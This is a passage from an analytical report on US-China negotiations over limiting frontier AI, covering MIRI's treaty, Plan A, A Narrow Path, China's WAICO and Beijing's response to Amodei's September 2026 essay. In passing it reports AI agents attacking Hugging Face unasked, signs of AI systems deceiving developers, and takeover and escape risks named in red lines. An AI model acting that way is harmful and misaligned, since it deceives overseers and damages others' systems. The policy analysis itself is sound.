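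He also complains that the plan treats Mongolia and Canada as convenient locations rather than countries with their own interests, and that it assumes worldwide participation would be "surprisingly easy". MIRI's treaty explicitly ranks other countries below the two leaders. Plan A has no such ranking, but it relies on Mongolia and Canada to host the most dangerous targets in the world.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out another gap in Plan A. The plan covers the visibility of computing power and the mutual threat in detail, but says almost nothing about how the two governments would make joint decisions. A member of the Plan A team replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and settled on open research and the mutual threat, leaving governments to "muddle through" the rest case by case. The member called this a significant improvement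 on the present situation. Beijing could hardly call such a loose plan an American constitution for AI, but it would also have no written guarantee of a say in decisions, whereas MIRI's treaty gives it a veto.

### Friedman's dilemma

Friedman's main objection is to what each side would get. Plan A would attract China by offering access to algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. He argues that these concessions are the most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington. If the terms instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see them as containment. Verification can't solve this problem, because it can only establish whether a country is keeping its promise, not why it should continue to.

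A simple calculation shows how fear of a catastrophe could still lead the two sides to agree. Suppose each government cares only about its share of the future gains from AI. Without a deal, both expect the United States to get 80 percent and China 20 percent, unless the race ends in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If Washington puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, its expected share from racing is 72 percent (0.8 × 0.9), so it should prefer any safe deal that gives it more. If Beijing sees the same risk, it should accept anything above 18 percent. Any American share between 72 and 82 percent would therefore suit both. If neither side feared a catastrophe, no split would give both more than they expect from racing.

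Plan A's terms are well outside that range. If Chinese companies caught up and the gains were split evenly, Washington should agree only if it thought the race had at least a 37.5 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. AI Futures Project's view of the danger explains why it thinks Washington might agree. *How to pace the US frontier*, which it published in August 2026, uses an illustrative 75 percent chance that AI would permanently take control if development ran at full speed. At that level of risk, the United States should accept as little as 20 percent of the gains. An American official who puts the risk at 10 percent would see the same deal as giving up too much.

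Optimism can also leave no deal that both states would accept. If Washington expects 80 percent of the gains without a deal and Beijing expects 40, the shares they demand add up to 108 percent, even when each fears a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. This example is simplified, since real governments don't think of AI as gains to be divided, and no deal would remove all the danger. The dilemma therefore doesn't always hold, but it does when the leading state isn't very afraid of catastrophe or when both states expect to win, and both conditions seem likely at present.

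Better terms would not answer Friedman's second argument. The plan predicts that Chinese leaders will change their minds once they understand what superintelligence could do. Friedman thinks they might understand it and still prefer a weaker AI industry of their own to a stronger international one that exposed their research, constrained their military and loosened the Communist Party's control. He cites no negotiating record, but Beijing's reluctance to import the H200s waiting in Hong Kong supports his argument.

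He thinks Washington would struggle as well, because American laboratories and data centers are private property whose owners could take their complaints to court, Congress controls the budget, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. In his view, the plan assumes that the American government could suddenly direct industry as China's does, and that China would become as open to auditors as America is.

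The US and Chinese governments might both reject the MIRI treaty. The US government would see it as giving up the American lead, while the Chinese government would notice that its developers couldn't match existing American models and that the United States could still block its purchases of chipmaking equipment.

Plan A does not appear to have answered Friedman directly. It is modest about its own prospects. By Friedman's account, individual authors gave it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and they estimated a 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. MIRI's researchers likewise wrote that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

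Friedman would start with smaller steps, such as advance notice of certain activities, limited visits to civilian data centers, crisis hotlines and some relief from export controls in return for cooperation. MIRI's researchers describe a possible path that begins similarly, with Washington and Beijing setting up secure communication channels, exchanging confidential information about data centers and warning each other about large training runs. Friedman and MIRI's researchers disagree more about whether such steps could ever lead to a halt than about how to begin.

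### Starting with American companies

Plan A puts the international deal before serious domestic regulation, but the AI Futures Project soon suggested, in its August proposal, that it might be better for the United States to slow its own companies first and seek an international agreement later. The proposal's first option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models.

This order fits Beijing's principle that the stronger side should go first. It also avoids Friedman's dilemma for a while, since China would not have to agree to anything. But the authors' reasoning could easily make Chinese officials suspicious. The authors expect the American slowdown to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to copy and less advanced methods to steal. Their illustrative plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover from 75 percent to about 40 percent "while staying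 ahead of China". The United States would tighten its limits if China did the same and relax them if China sped up.

MIRI's researchers are more pessimistic about the United States acting alone. They estimated in 2025 that if it paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. The two views are compatible if Chinese developers can close the present gap but would then advance more slowly without American models to learn from.

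### Testing A Narrow Path against Chinese politics

A third plan, *A Narrow Path*, comes from ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. It would begin with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful AI models. Governments would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems or can escape their environments, and require strict licenses for models above a certain size. National regulators, working independently of politicians, would enforce the rules under an international treaty.

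A participant in a policy sprint run by Apart Research, which organizes short research projects on AI safety, examined how this phase would fare in China's political system after China had signed. The participant compared four of the plan's assumptions with published cases from other Chinese industries and imagined a way each assumption could fail.

The independent regulator did worst because Chinese agencies answer to the Party and the government. The author cites the power industry in the early 2000s and Ant Group's canceled share sale in 2020 as signs that politics can override them. The Ant example is ambiguous because it also shows that Beijing can halt a powerful company when it wants to. It stopped one of the largest share sales in history days before trading was due to begin.

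Local governments were another weak point, because officials earn promotion through growth and investment and might shield a successful AI company from inspectors. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Companies could also evade the rules on their own. In one hypothetical case, a company trains several models below the licensing threshold on untracked chips, then merges them into a much stronger system.

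The last finding is that China's national government has more reason to comply while it needs foreign chips and markets, and will have less to lose by breaking the treaty as it learns to make its own chips. The author expects this to be the biggest obstacle to an ambitious treaty. The finding suggests that supporters should seek an agreement early, and gives them a reason to restrict chipmaking equipment as MIRI proposes. But a treaty that relies on keeping China dependent would confirm the suspicion that the United States wants to hold it back.

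The author recommends borrowing from China's civilian nuclear industry, where international inspectors work alongside agencies within Party-led ministries. Treaty drafters could then ask for competent, verifiable supervision instead of independence. MIRI's treaty already comes closer to this, since American inspectors would work at Chinese sites rather than rely on a Chinese regulator's word.

This short exercise by one outsider deserves limited weight. Its cases come from electricity, finance, pollution and shopping apps, and in most of them the central government had less at stake than it would in a treaty with the United States. The author looked for ways the plan could fail in China but did not do the same for American regulators, companies or state governments. The author also warned against concluding that China can't be a partner, and thought the United States and its leading AI companies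 might currently be the larger obstacle.

### No Chinese reply

No Chinese official, company or scholar seems to have published a response to any of the three plans in English, though there may be discussion in Chinese. This silence is weak evidence of hostility, because Beijing has no reason to answer privately written drafts that Washington hasn't adopted. Commenting on the terms would also reveal part of its bargaining position without getting anything in return.

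The Center for International Security and Strategy at China's Tsinghua University has held 14 rounds of talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019. The center calls on China and the United States to work together on developing AI as well as governing it. MIRI's treaty would stop most frontier development, while Plan A, which would slow progress and share research, is closer to what the center asks for.

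## Proposals from China, Russia and BRICS, and Chinese support for limits

China has published its own proposals for governing AI since 2023. None of them includes a limit on computing power, and the later ones call for building more of it. Over the same period, some of China's best-known computer scientists have signed statements in favor of limits much stricter than anything their government has proposed.

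### The 2023 Initiative

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's program of building infrastructure abroad. The United States had tightened its chip controls the day before, but Chinese officials must have written the initiative earlier. China's ambassador sent the text to the UN Secretary-General within a week (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

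In its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, "should have equal rights to develop and use AI". It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries, and the disruption of supply chains through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The initiative names no country, but American chip controls are the obvious target.

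On sovereignty, China wants companies that sell AI abroad to obey the laws of the buyer's country, and it opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's social system. These principles would protect the Communist Party's control of information at home. They also appeal to governments that worry about American platforms for other reasons.

In a clause on loss of control, China calls on developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and to build systems that people can review, monitor and trace. It also calls on governments to test systems and regulate them by level of risk. It proposes no threshold at which anyone would have to stop, and the text mentions neither chips nor computing power.

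China also asks for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules for all countries". A freeze at present levels would be hard to reconcile with equal opportunities, because it would preserve the American lead. An equal ceiling would meet the demand for equal rules, but China could still complain that a very low one took away its right to develop. An equal cap on the largest training runs would conflict least with the Initiative, since most countries will never attempt a run of that size.

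### From equal rights to more computing power

On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. The resolution had more than 140 sponsors and American support. Fu Cong, who had turned down nuclear talks with Washington in 2020, introduced it as China's ambassador to the UN.

The resolution covers only non-military AI. It calls for closing the gap between rich and poor countries, a non-discriminatory business environment, and respect for national sovereignty. It is not binding and sets no limit on compute. China accepted milder wording than in its contested resolutions on peaceful uses of technology, and every country agreed to the text. Supporting it required no concessions from the United States, which tightened its chip controls again that December.

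China published a longer program, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), at its annual AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the Trump administration released its own AI plan. China's plan is close to the opposite of a compute limit. It calls on governments to "reduce and remove technology barriers" and to "speed up the construction" of computing power and data centers around the world, and on leading AI countries to help poorer ones build infrastructure.

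The Action Plan is milder about American policy than the Initiative, dropping the references to coercive measures and exclusive groups. It is also vaguer about control, because China asks for AI in general to be safe and controllable but does not repeat the demand that it always remain under human control. China also asks for risk assessments, emergency response and ways to trace AI services. The plan says that "non-sensitive technology resources" should flow openly, so China accepts that some technology is too sensitive to share.

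China wants a "unified computing power standard system", apparently so that data centers in different places can work together. This could be useful to treaty drafters, because a compute treaty would also need an agreed unit, and Beijing would find it harder to reject a standard that Chinese engineers had helped to write than one based on the Nvidia H100.

A further plan in July 2026 covered eight areas, including better access to computing power, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

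### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), at the 2025 conference. He warned of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO has its headquarters (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026)). They included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed two weeks later, Sputnik (2026) reported, and the total had reached 38 by November. The original 29 included no G7 or EU countries, according to The Business Times' *Waico*, and did not include India.

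Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia signed in July. In November, Washington singled out five countries for chip licensing, including these three. Singapore was also on the list but had not joined, so membership probably wasn't the cause. Officials in the three member countries do now have a Chinese-led organization in which to complain.

Konstantinos Magliveras, a Greek professor of international law, went through the agreement article by article (Magliveras (2026)). Its stated purposes resemble China's earlier proposals:

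| Subject | Initiative, 2023 | Action Plan, 2025 | WAICO agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal access | Equal rights to develop and use AI | Help the Global South obtain and use AI | Make AI technology and services more accessible |
| Technology barriers | Opposes monopolies and unilateral coercion | "Reduce and remove" them | An open and non-discriminatory environment |
| Sovereignty | Foreign suppliers obey local law; no interference | Respect sovereignty and differences in development | Respect for sovereignty as a principle |
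| Loss of control | AI always under human control | AI should be safe and controllable | Members address AI risks together |
| Compute | Not mentioned | Build more, and faster | No power to set a ceiling |

The organization is meant to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, train people, and coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards. It deals only with civilian AI, so it could not monitor a compute limit that covered military data centers.

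The organization is also meant to leave its members free to develop AI. Chinese state television, in a report carried by the business news outlet Yicai (2026), said that joining would bring no "unnecessary" constraints on any country's AI development. That wording still allows for necessary constraints, but a government recruiting members for a future compute limit would be unlikely to promote the organization this way.

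WAICO's voting rules give other members more say than the American draft treaty, which would give vetoes only to the United States and China. WAICO's members try for consensus first. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided two-thirds of the members attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and as few as 18 votes could pass a decision China opposed. China would lose little by being outvoted, though, because the organization has no evident means of forcing a member to do anything. China also has influence beyond its vote as the host, the founder and by far the strongest AI power among the members.

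China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, in a decision printed by Beijing Daily (2026), and the foreign ministry said China was the first country to ratify it (La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*). Russia's government accepted it later that month. The agreement needs three ratifications to take effect. The Russian business site Klerk.ru says it took effect on 26 November, but gives the same date for Russia's decree and may have confused the two.

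Magliveras warns that if only three countries ratified, any two of them could meet and take decisions, which would make WAICO little more than a bilateral arrangement. He also thinks WAICO could eventually produce binding rules, though its members would have to want them. He doesn't expect such rules from the UN's present AI bodies.

### BRICS and Russia

In Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, the leaders of the BRICS countries, including Russia and China, agreed on a non-binding statement about AI governance. They wanted the UN to have the central role and developing countries to have wider access to AI, and they insisted that each country govern AI under its own laws. They recognized that AI carries risks but proposed no cap on computing power.

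India and the United Arab Emirates, both BRICS members, joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain group, within eight months of the Rio summit. They evidently saw no conflict between asking for UN rules and getting chips through Washington. A BRICS statement is therefore poor evidence of how its members would vote on a treaty, because only some of them could expect a good quota.

Russia's position overlaps with China's, but Russia has little AI computing power of its own, and American rules effectively bar it from buying advanced chips. China can hope to catch up with the United States, while Russia's more realistic aim is to avoid depending entirely on either country.

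President Vladimir Putin told students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and that nobody should have a monopoly. In November 2023 he told a conference in Moscow that banning AI was impossible because others would develop it and Russia would fall behind. He also called Western dominance of the technology in Russia unacceptable. His objection to a ban concerns cheating and competition, so it would apply to a limit that bound all states equally as well as to one imposed by a dominant power.

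Russia also differs from China on military AI. When the General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4, Russia voted against it and China abstained. The resolution only expressed concern and asked for a report.

Russian officials welcomed WAICO cautiously. Maria Zakharova, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, called it an "additional" mechanism for helping developing countries and said it would give states equal rights in AI, according to Xinhua's Russian service (2026). The ministry also said that WAICO should treat the UN as the central forum and that Russia would work to have all members' interests taken into account, the news site Rambler reported, citing the state agency TASS. Russia has a veto in the UN Security Council but only one vote in WAICO, so it has reason to want the new body to stay secondary. The remark about members'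 interests may also reflect some worry about Chinese control.

Russia does not accept a compute limit in any of these statements. An equal ceiling would barely constrain Russia today, because the United States and China would reach it long before Russia did. A freeze would be the worst outcome for Russia, since it would keep the country's computing power close to zero.

### Chinese scientists who want limits

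The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior Chinese and Western scientists since October 2023. At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on red lines for AI systems. Under these, a system should not be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. It also should not seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks, or deceive its designers and regulators about whether it can do any of these things.

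The participants also asked governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Registration doesn't itself limit computing power, but a government can't enforce a limit without knowing who is training which models. This request is closer to a compute limit than any of the Chinese government's proposals.

The Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu; and Xue Lan, who heads a national committee of experts on AI governance. Participants at another meeting in the series, held in Shanghai in July 2025, warned that some AI systems already showed signs of deceiving their developers. They called for red lines that outsiders could verify.

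Yao and Zhang then signed a statement released in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. The ban would apply to everyone, and the statement sets no ratio between countries or chip quota, so it avoids the questions that would divide Washington and Beijing in a negotiation.

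These signatures commit only the people who gave them, but they are hard to reconcile with the skeptics' argument that the experts who advise China's leaders don't take catastrophic risk seriously. Xue advises the government on AI, and Xi wrote to Yao in June 2024 to praise his work. Neither fact means that Xi shares their fears. But prominent Chinese academics have to be careful about what they sign with foreigners, and the authorities let one of these meetings take place in Beijing and another in Shanghai. Chinese officials evidently don't treat a call for strict limits on AI as disloyal in itself.

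The signatories may also be unrepresentative. The organizers invited scientists who were willing to discuss extreme risks, and the signature lists don't show how many declined. American scientists have signed the same statements without persuading their government to adopt them.

One Chinese company has gone a little further by promising to stop under certain conditions. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Z.AI, then called Zhipu, joined American competitors and European companies in promising not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep severe risks below set thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, and nobody enforces the promise.

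### The AI Safety Governance Framework

A national standards committee first published China's AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. That version already warned that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. Version 3.0 names self-improvement and deception as risks, and both were also on the scientists' list of red lines.

The framework carries more weight than a scientist's signature because a committee under China's internet regulator issued it. But it is guidance, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law. Officials use some of the committee's other technical documents to decide whether a company may release a chatbot to the public, which has made those documents binding in practice. The framework's warnings could become binding in the same way.

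Naming a danger also doesn't commit a government to a particular remedy. An official worried about self-improving AI could cap training runs or forbid certain kinds of research. Chinese regulators have generally preferred to make companies register their products and pass tests before release, which leaves them free to buy as many chips as they can get. The framework is good evidence that Chinese officials know about the risks an American negotiator would raise, but much weaker evidence that they would accept an American solution.

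The government has made similar points to foreign audiences. The chair's statement from the 2026 Shanghai conference called for open-source development, support for WAICO and stronger safeguards on frontier models, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026).

### What Chinese people think about slowing AI

The most relevant survey is small and old. In April 2023, researchers in Beijing led by Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, asked 566 people in China about an open letter that had just called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. A little over a quarter supported the pause. More than 90 percent wanted an ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in services to the public.

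The respondents were not a representative sample, and people who answer a survey about an open letter on AI probably follow the subject. They also gave their views on a pause in general. Some opponents might have supported the same pause under a treaty that bound American companies, and some supporters might have favored it in 2023 only because GPT-4 was American and a pause would have given Chinese companies time to catch up.

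Larger surveys cover AI in everyday life. In a 2024 poll by the research company Ipsos, 83 percent of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Ipsos interviewed people online, which tends to leave out poorer and rural Chinese. The results suggest a Chinese leader would face little public pressure to slow AI down. They are weaker evidence of views on limiting frontier models, because a person can like a translation app and still want strict control of much more powerful systems.

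No published survey seems to have asked Chinese experts or officials whether they would accept an agreed limit on computing power.

### Diplomacy or a real preference

Critics see China's proposals mainly as a way to gain influence. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, told CEIAS, a research institute on Asia, that Beijing uses talk of "true multilateralism" to justify parallel institutions under its own leadership. Magliveras calls WAICO a project that a single state devised and has so far carried out.

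WAICO's design partly supports them. In the 2023 Initiative, China backed discussions on an international AI institution "within the United Nations framework". It then founded one outside the UN system, as Caixin Global (2026) points out, with headquarters in Shanghai. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He added that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Chinese state media had an obvious reason to print the remark, but his point applies equally to a treaty run by Washington and Beijing.

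Some of China's conduct appears to conflict with its principles. Its rare-earth controls of October 2025 were a unilateral coercive measure, and its guidance against foreign chips is a technology barrier. Beijing can defend both as responses to American pressure, but if it held these principles for their own sake, they would have constrained it more.

The evidence that China means what it says about access is stronger. It has complained about export restrictions at the UN since 2021, before the first American rule on AI chips, and has asked for equal access in every AI proposal since. Chinese companies also release many of their best models for anyone to download. They do this partly to win users from American competitors, but a user such as a hospital in Kenya can run a downloaded model without anyone in China being able to switch it off later.

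The two explanations are compatible, because China gains from the rules it asks for. Fewer export restrictions would give it better chips, and more AI in developing countries would give it customers and votes. China probably cares less about UN rules than about access. It has used the UN where it had a majority, and set up its own organization when it wanted something faster that it could shape.

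An American negotiator could use these proposals to decide which terms to offer. China has argued for more computing power in developing countries, so it could defend a cap on the few largest training runs much more easily than small national quotas, if the cap came with chips or access to AI models for everyone else. Such a cap would also fit the red lines that Yao, Zhang and Xue have signed.

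## Beijing's answer to the September 2026 call to slow AI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. He wanted China to cooperate in slowing AI, and he also wanted Washington to keep denying China advanced chips. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceX supported him in general terms. But none of them took up his demands about China, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"*.

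### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for his appeal. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because companies were using it to build its successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now he thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

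Amodei's plan has three steps. AI companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, to check whether the companies were keeping their promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". Amodei did not insist on this order. He also said that pacing means taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting training.

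Amodei accepted that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, according to Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*. He wrote that global pacing "will require cooperation with China", as quoted in WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). But he also wanted Washington to keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of Chinese hands. He also asked it to act against smugglers and Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wanted better protection against model theft and unauthorized distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

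Amodei wrote openly that these measures were meant to slow China and, if the United States carried them out well, would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Global Times quotes this line in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, and Chinese critics returned to it repeatedly.

### Why he wanted both

The argument for pairing a slowdown with chip restrictions is that a wider American lead in AI models would allow time for safety work without Beijing's agreement. With a lead of seven months, as Epoch AI estimated, the United States would end up five months behind if American companies delayed their models by a year and Chinese companies carried on as before. With a lead of eighteen months, it would still be six months ahead after the same delay.

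According to TVN24, Amodei also argued that AI could let the Chinese Communist Party dominate democracies militarily, so he wanted democracies to keep the largest lead they could. Anthropic had already argued for tighter controls in two scenarios for 2028. In its preferred scenario, democracies had a "commanding lead", which Anthropic thought would avoid a "destabilizing neck-and-neck" contest. On this view, a close race is the most dangerous situation because either side could fall behind by being careful.

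A deal would remove only one of these two reasons. If China agreed to slow at the same rate as the United States, neither would gain on the other, and American companies would no longer need a wider lead in order to be cautious. The military reason would remain, and Amodei seems to have meant it seriously, because in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he described his third step as seeking coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", which would require China to cooperate without getting the chips.

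Amodei's proposal is harder for Beijing to accept than a freeze. A freeze would preserve the current ratio of American to Chinese computing power, but Amodei wanted measures that would raise it, and he offered China nothing in return except a safer technology. The charge of hegemony therefore fits his essay fairly well, mostly because of the chip restrictions.

The essay is a poor test of whether China would see any slowdown as hegemonic, because Beijing had been condemning American chip controls for four years before anyone attached a slowdown to them. If a government that resents every slowdown had a 95 percent chance of attacking such an essay, and one that resents only the chip controls had a 90 percent chance, an attack would raise the odds that Beijing resents every slowdown by less than 6 percent. The parts of the essay that each Chinese speaker attacked, and whether that speaker represented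 the government, are more useful evidence.

### Who spoke for Beijing

The only official response came from the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun. Asked about the essay at a press conference on 14 September, he said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interest. In a fuller version published by the Global Times, he also called on all parties to promote open and inclusive AI development. In the published quotations, Guo didn't mention hegemony or chips, and he didn't reject a slowdown.

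The Global Times, which belongs to the Communist Party's People's Daily, had used harsher language in an editorial the day before. The newspaper called the essay a "Cold War playbook" disguised as rational concern for safety, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). The Standard's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, a longer version of the same Reuters report, adds that the newspaper said the essay's true aims were to curb Chinese AI, uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology", and exclude China from global AI governance.

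ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU.* (2026) lists three specific measures that the newspaper also objected to in its editorial: the ban on selling China powerful chips and chipmaking machines, the campaign against distillation, and tighter security to stop the theft of model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned). The newspaper accused Amodei of wanting to "strangle" Chinese AI first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards. That is a little unfair, since he had said that the steps need not follow in strict order. But he did hope to widen the American lead for three to five years, and a Chinese reader could reasonably doubt that much would be left to negotiate by then.

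Some reports attributed words to the Chinese government that it had not used about the essay. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi Jinping himself called the appeal a "Cold War playbook", but Xi is not known to have commented on it. Stan writes that the commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in ...". The ministry did use those words, but the Global Times report dates them to the Wednesday before the essay came out. The ministry was replying to American accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale.

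The correction changes what the government was complaining about. In the same statement, the commerce ministry accused Washington of trying to "monopolize computing power" and suppress competition. Beijing does therefore make the charge of hegemony officially, but that week it made the charge about access to technology, in a dispute over how Chinese companies train their models. When a reporter asked about a slowdown five days later, the foreign ministry used milder words. The difference may mean little, since the commerce ministry handles trade disputes and often takes a sharper tone, and Xi was due to meet Trump on 24 September.

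China Daily, the government's main English-language newspaper, had also been writing about distillation. In the headline of its August editorial, *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026), the newspaper accused Americans of blaming China while distilling Chinese models themselves. The editorial appeared five weeks before the essay, so it was part of the trade dispute rather than a reaction to the essay.

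Several Western reports grouped an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, with the responses to Amodei's essay. The article appeared in the state magazine China Cyberspace on 13 September, hours after the essay, so Chen had almost certainly written it before the essay was published. He accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. He also named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of new dangers, and warned that foreign organizations could now find software weaknesses at scale and carry out complex cyberattacks on China's critical infrastructure.

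The minister's fears give him a reason to want American companies to slow down, since they make the models he is worried about, but he did not propose a slowdown. According to 14ymedio's *China acusa a EE UU de librar una "guerra fría"*, he asked for domestic measures, namely a "security barrier" around AI in China and closer supervision of data, algorithms, computing infrastructure and applications. He also described AI as a field of "great-power rivalry". But his article shows that one of China's most powerful security officials takes the dangers of frontier models seriously, at least those of American models.

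### Which part they objected to

The Global Times also interviewed six Chinese experts, three on the day after the essay and three for Qi's (2026) report of 16 September, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*. None of them spoke for the government, and a party newspaper chose whom to quote. Their comments are still useful because they separate complaints that the editorial combined.

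| Speaker | On slowing AI | On restricting China | On who should make the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo Jiakun, foreign ministry | No stated view | General criticism of confrontation | All parties should work together |
| Global Times editorial | A pretext | Main objection | The United States wants to shut China out |
| Xiang Ligang, technology commentator | No direct objection | Contradicts the call for cooperation | Dialogue and coordination among many countries |
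| Xiao Qian, Tsinghua University | No direct objection | Protects Anthropic from Chinese competitors | No stated view |
| Liu Shaoshan, robotics researcher | Companies gain by making AI sound dangerous | Mixes safety with commerce and national security | Nobody should decide who may develop AI |
| Ma Jihua, telecoms expert | A way to stop rivals catching up | Part of the same effort | No stated view |
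| Li Yong, trade researcher | An excuse that protects investors | Serves American hegemony | No stated view |
| Zhou Mi, trade researcher | No direct objection | Zero-sum thinking | Coordination among major economies |

The restrictions drew the most consistent criticism. Xiang put it most clearly when he pointed out that Amodei admitted he would need China's cooperation but in the same essay asked for limits on its chips, computing power and models. Xiao, the vice dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, thought Amodei wanted to cut Chinese companies off from American technology to protect his own company, because they give away models that compete with Anthropic's on price and performance.

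Ma and Li attacked the slowdown itself. Ma argued that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead will want everyone else to slow down, and he predicted that "no company will actually slow down". He partly doubted that the offer was sincere, and evidence could resolve that doubt. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, who could eventually confirm whether a company had slowed. But working with evaluators isn't itself a slowdown, so it doesn't yet disprove Ma's prediction.

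According to the report in which Ma appears, Amodei's call to slow down and the Trump administration's refusal to do so are both attempts to contain China. If both count as containment, nothing an American could say about the pace of AI would be evidence against the theory. But the report is right that both camps want to keep the American lead.

China's complaint about exclusion is weaker than its complaint about chips, because Amodei proposed coordination with China. But his plan would let companies in democratic countries agree on standards among themselves, perhaps before anyone had consulted Beijing. China has asked since 2023 for an equal part in writing the rules, and it would probably have objected to this even if Amodei had left chips out.

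Liu, who works at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, comes closest of the six to a developer's view. He thought people should take the long-term risks seriously, but he also said that once people believe AI will decide the future of civilization, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its value and makes it harder for others to enter the market. This suspicion about motives isn't unique to a weaker state, since American critics had raised it too. The Global Times quoted one of them, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who accused Amodei of trying to concentrate technological and economic power in Anthropic.

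A Chinese AI engineer had already responded to an earlier essay by Amodei on export controls and the Chinese company DeepSeek. In Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, the engineer argues that controls may change the pace of competition but can't stop other countries from developing advanced AI. Someone who believes this has less reason to fear American hegemony or to make concessions to have the controls lifted.

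### Earlier calls to slow down

Chinese readers had earlier been less hostile to Amodei. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the risks of advanced AI. According to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), AI Era, an influential WeChat account, published a faithful and earnest summary the next day. The account told its readers that the power AI would soon give humanity was also a sword of Damocles.

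The January essay also opposed selling chips to China, so the chip restrictions alone can't explain the change in tone. The audience was different, since AI Era writes for people interested in technology and the Global Times writes about politics. The timing was also worse, because in the week before the September essay, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. Support from Altman and Musk also made the essay look more like the position of a whole industry. Some Chinese engineers may well have read the September essay as sympathetically as the January one.

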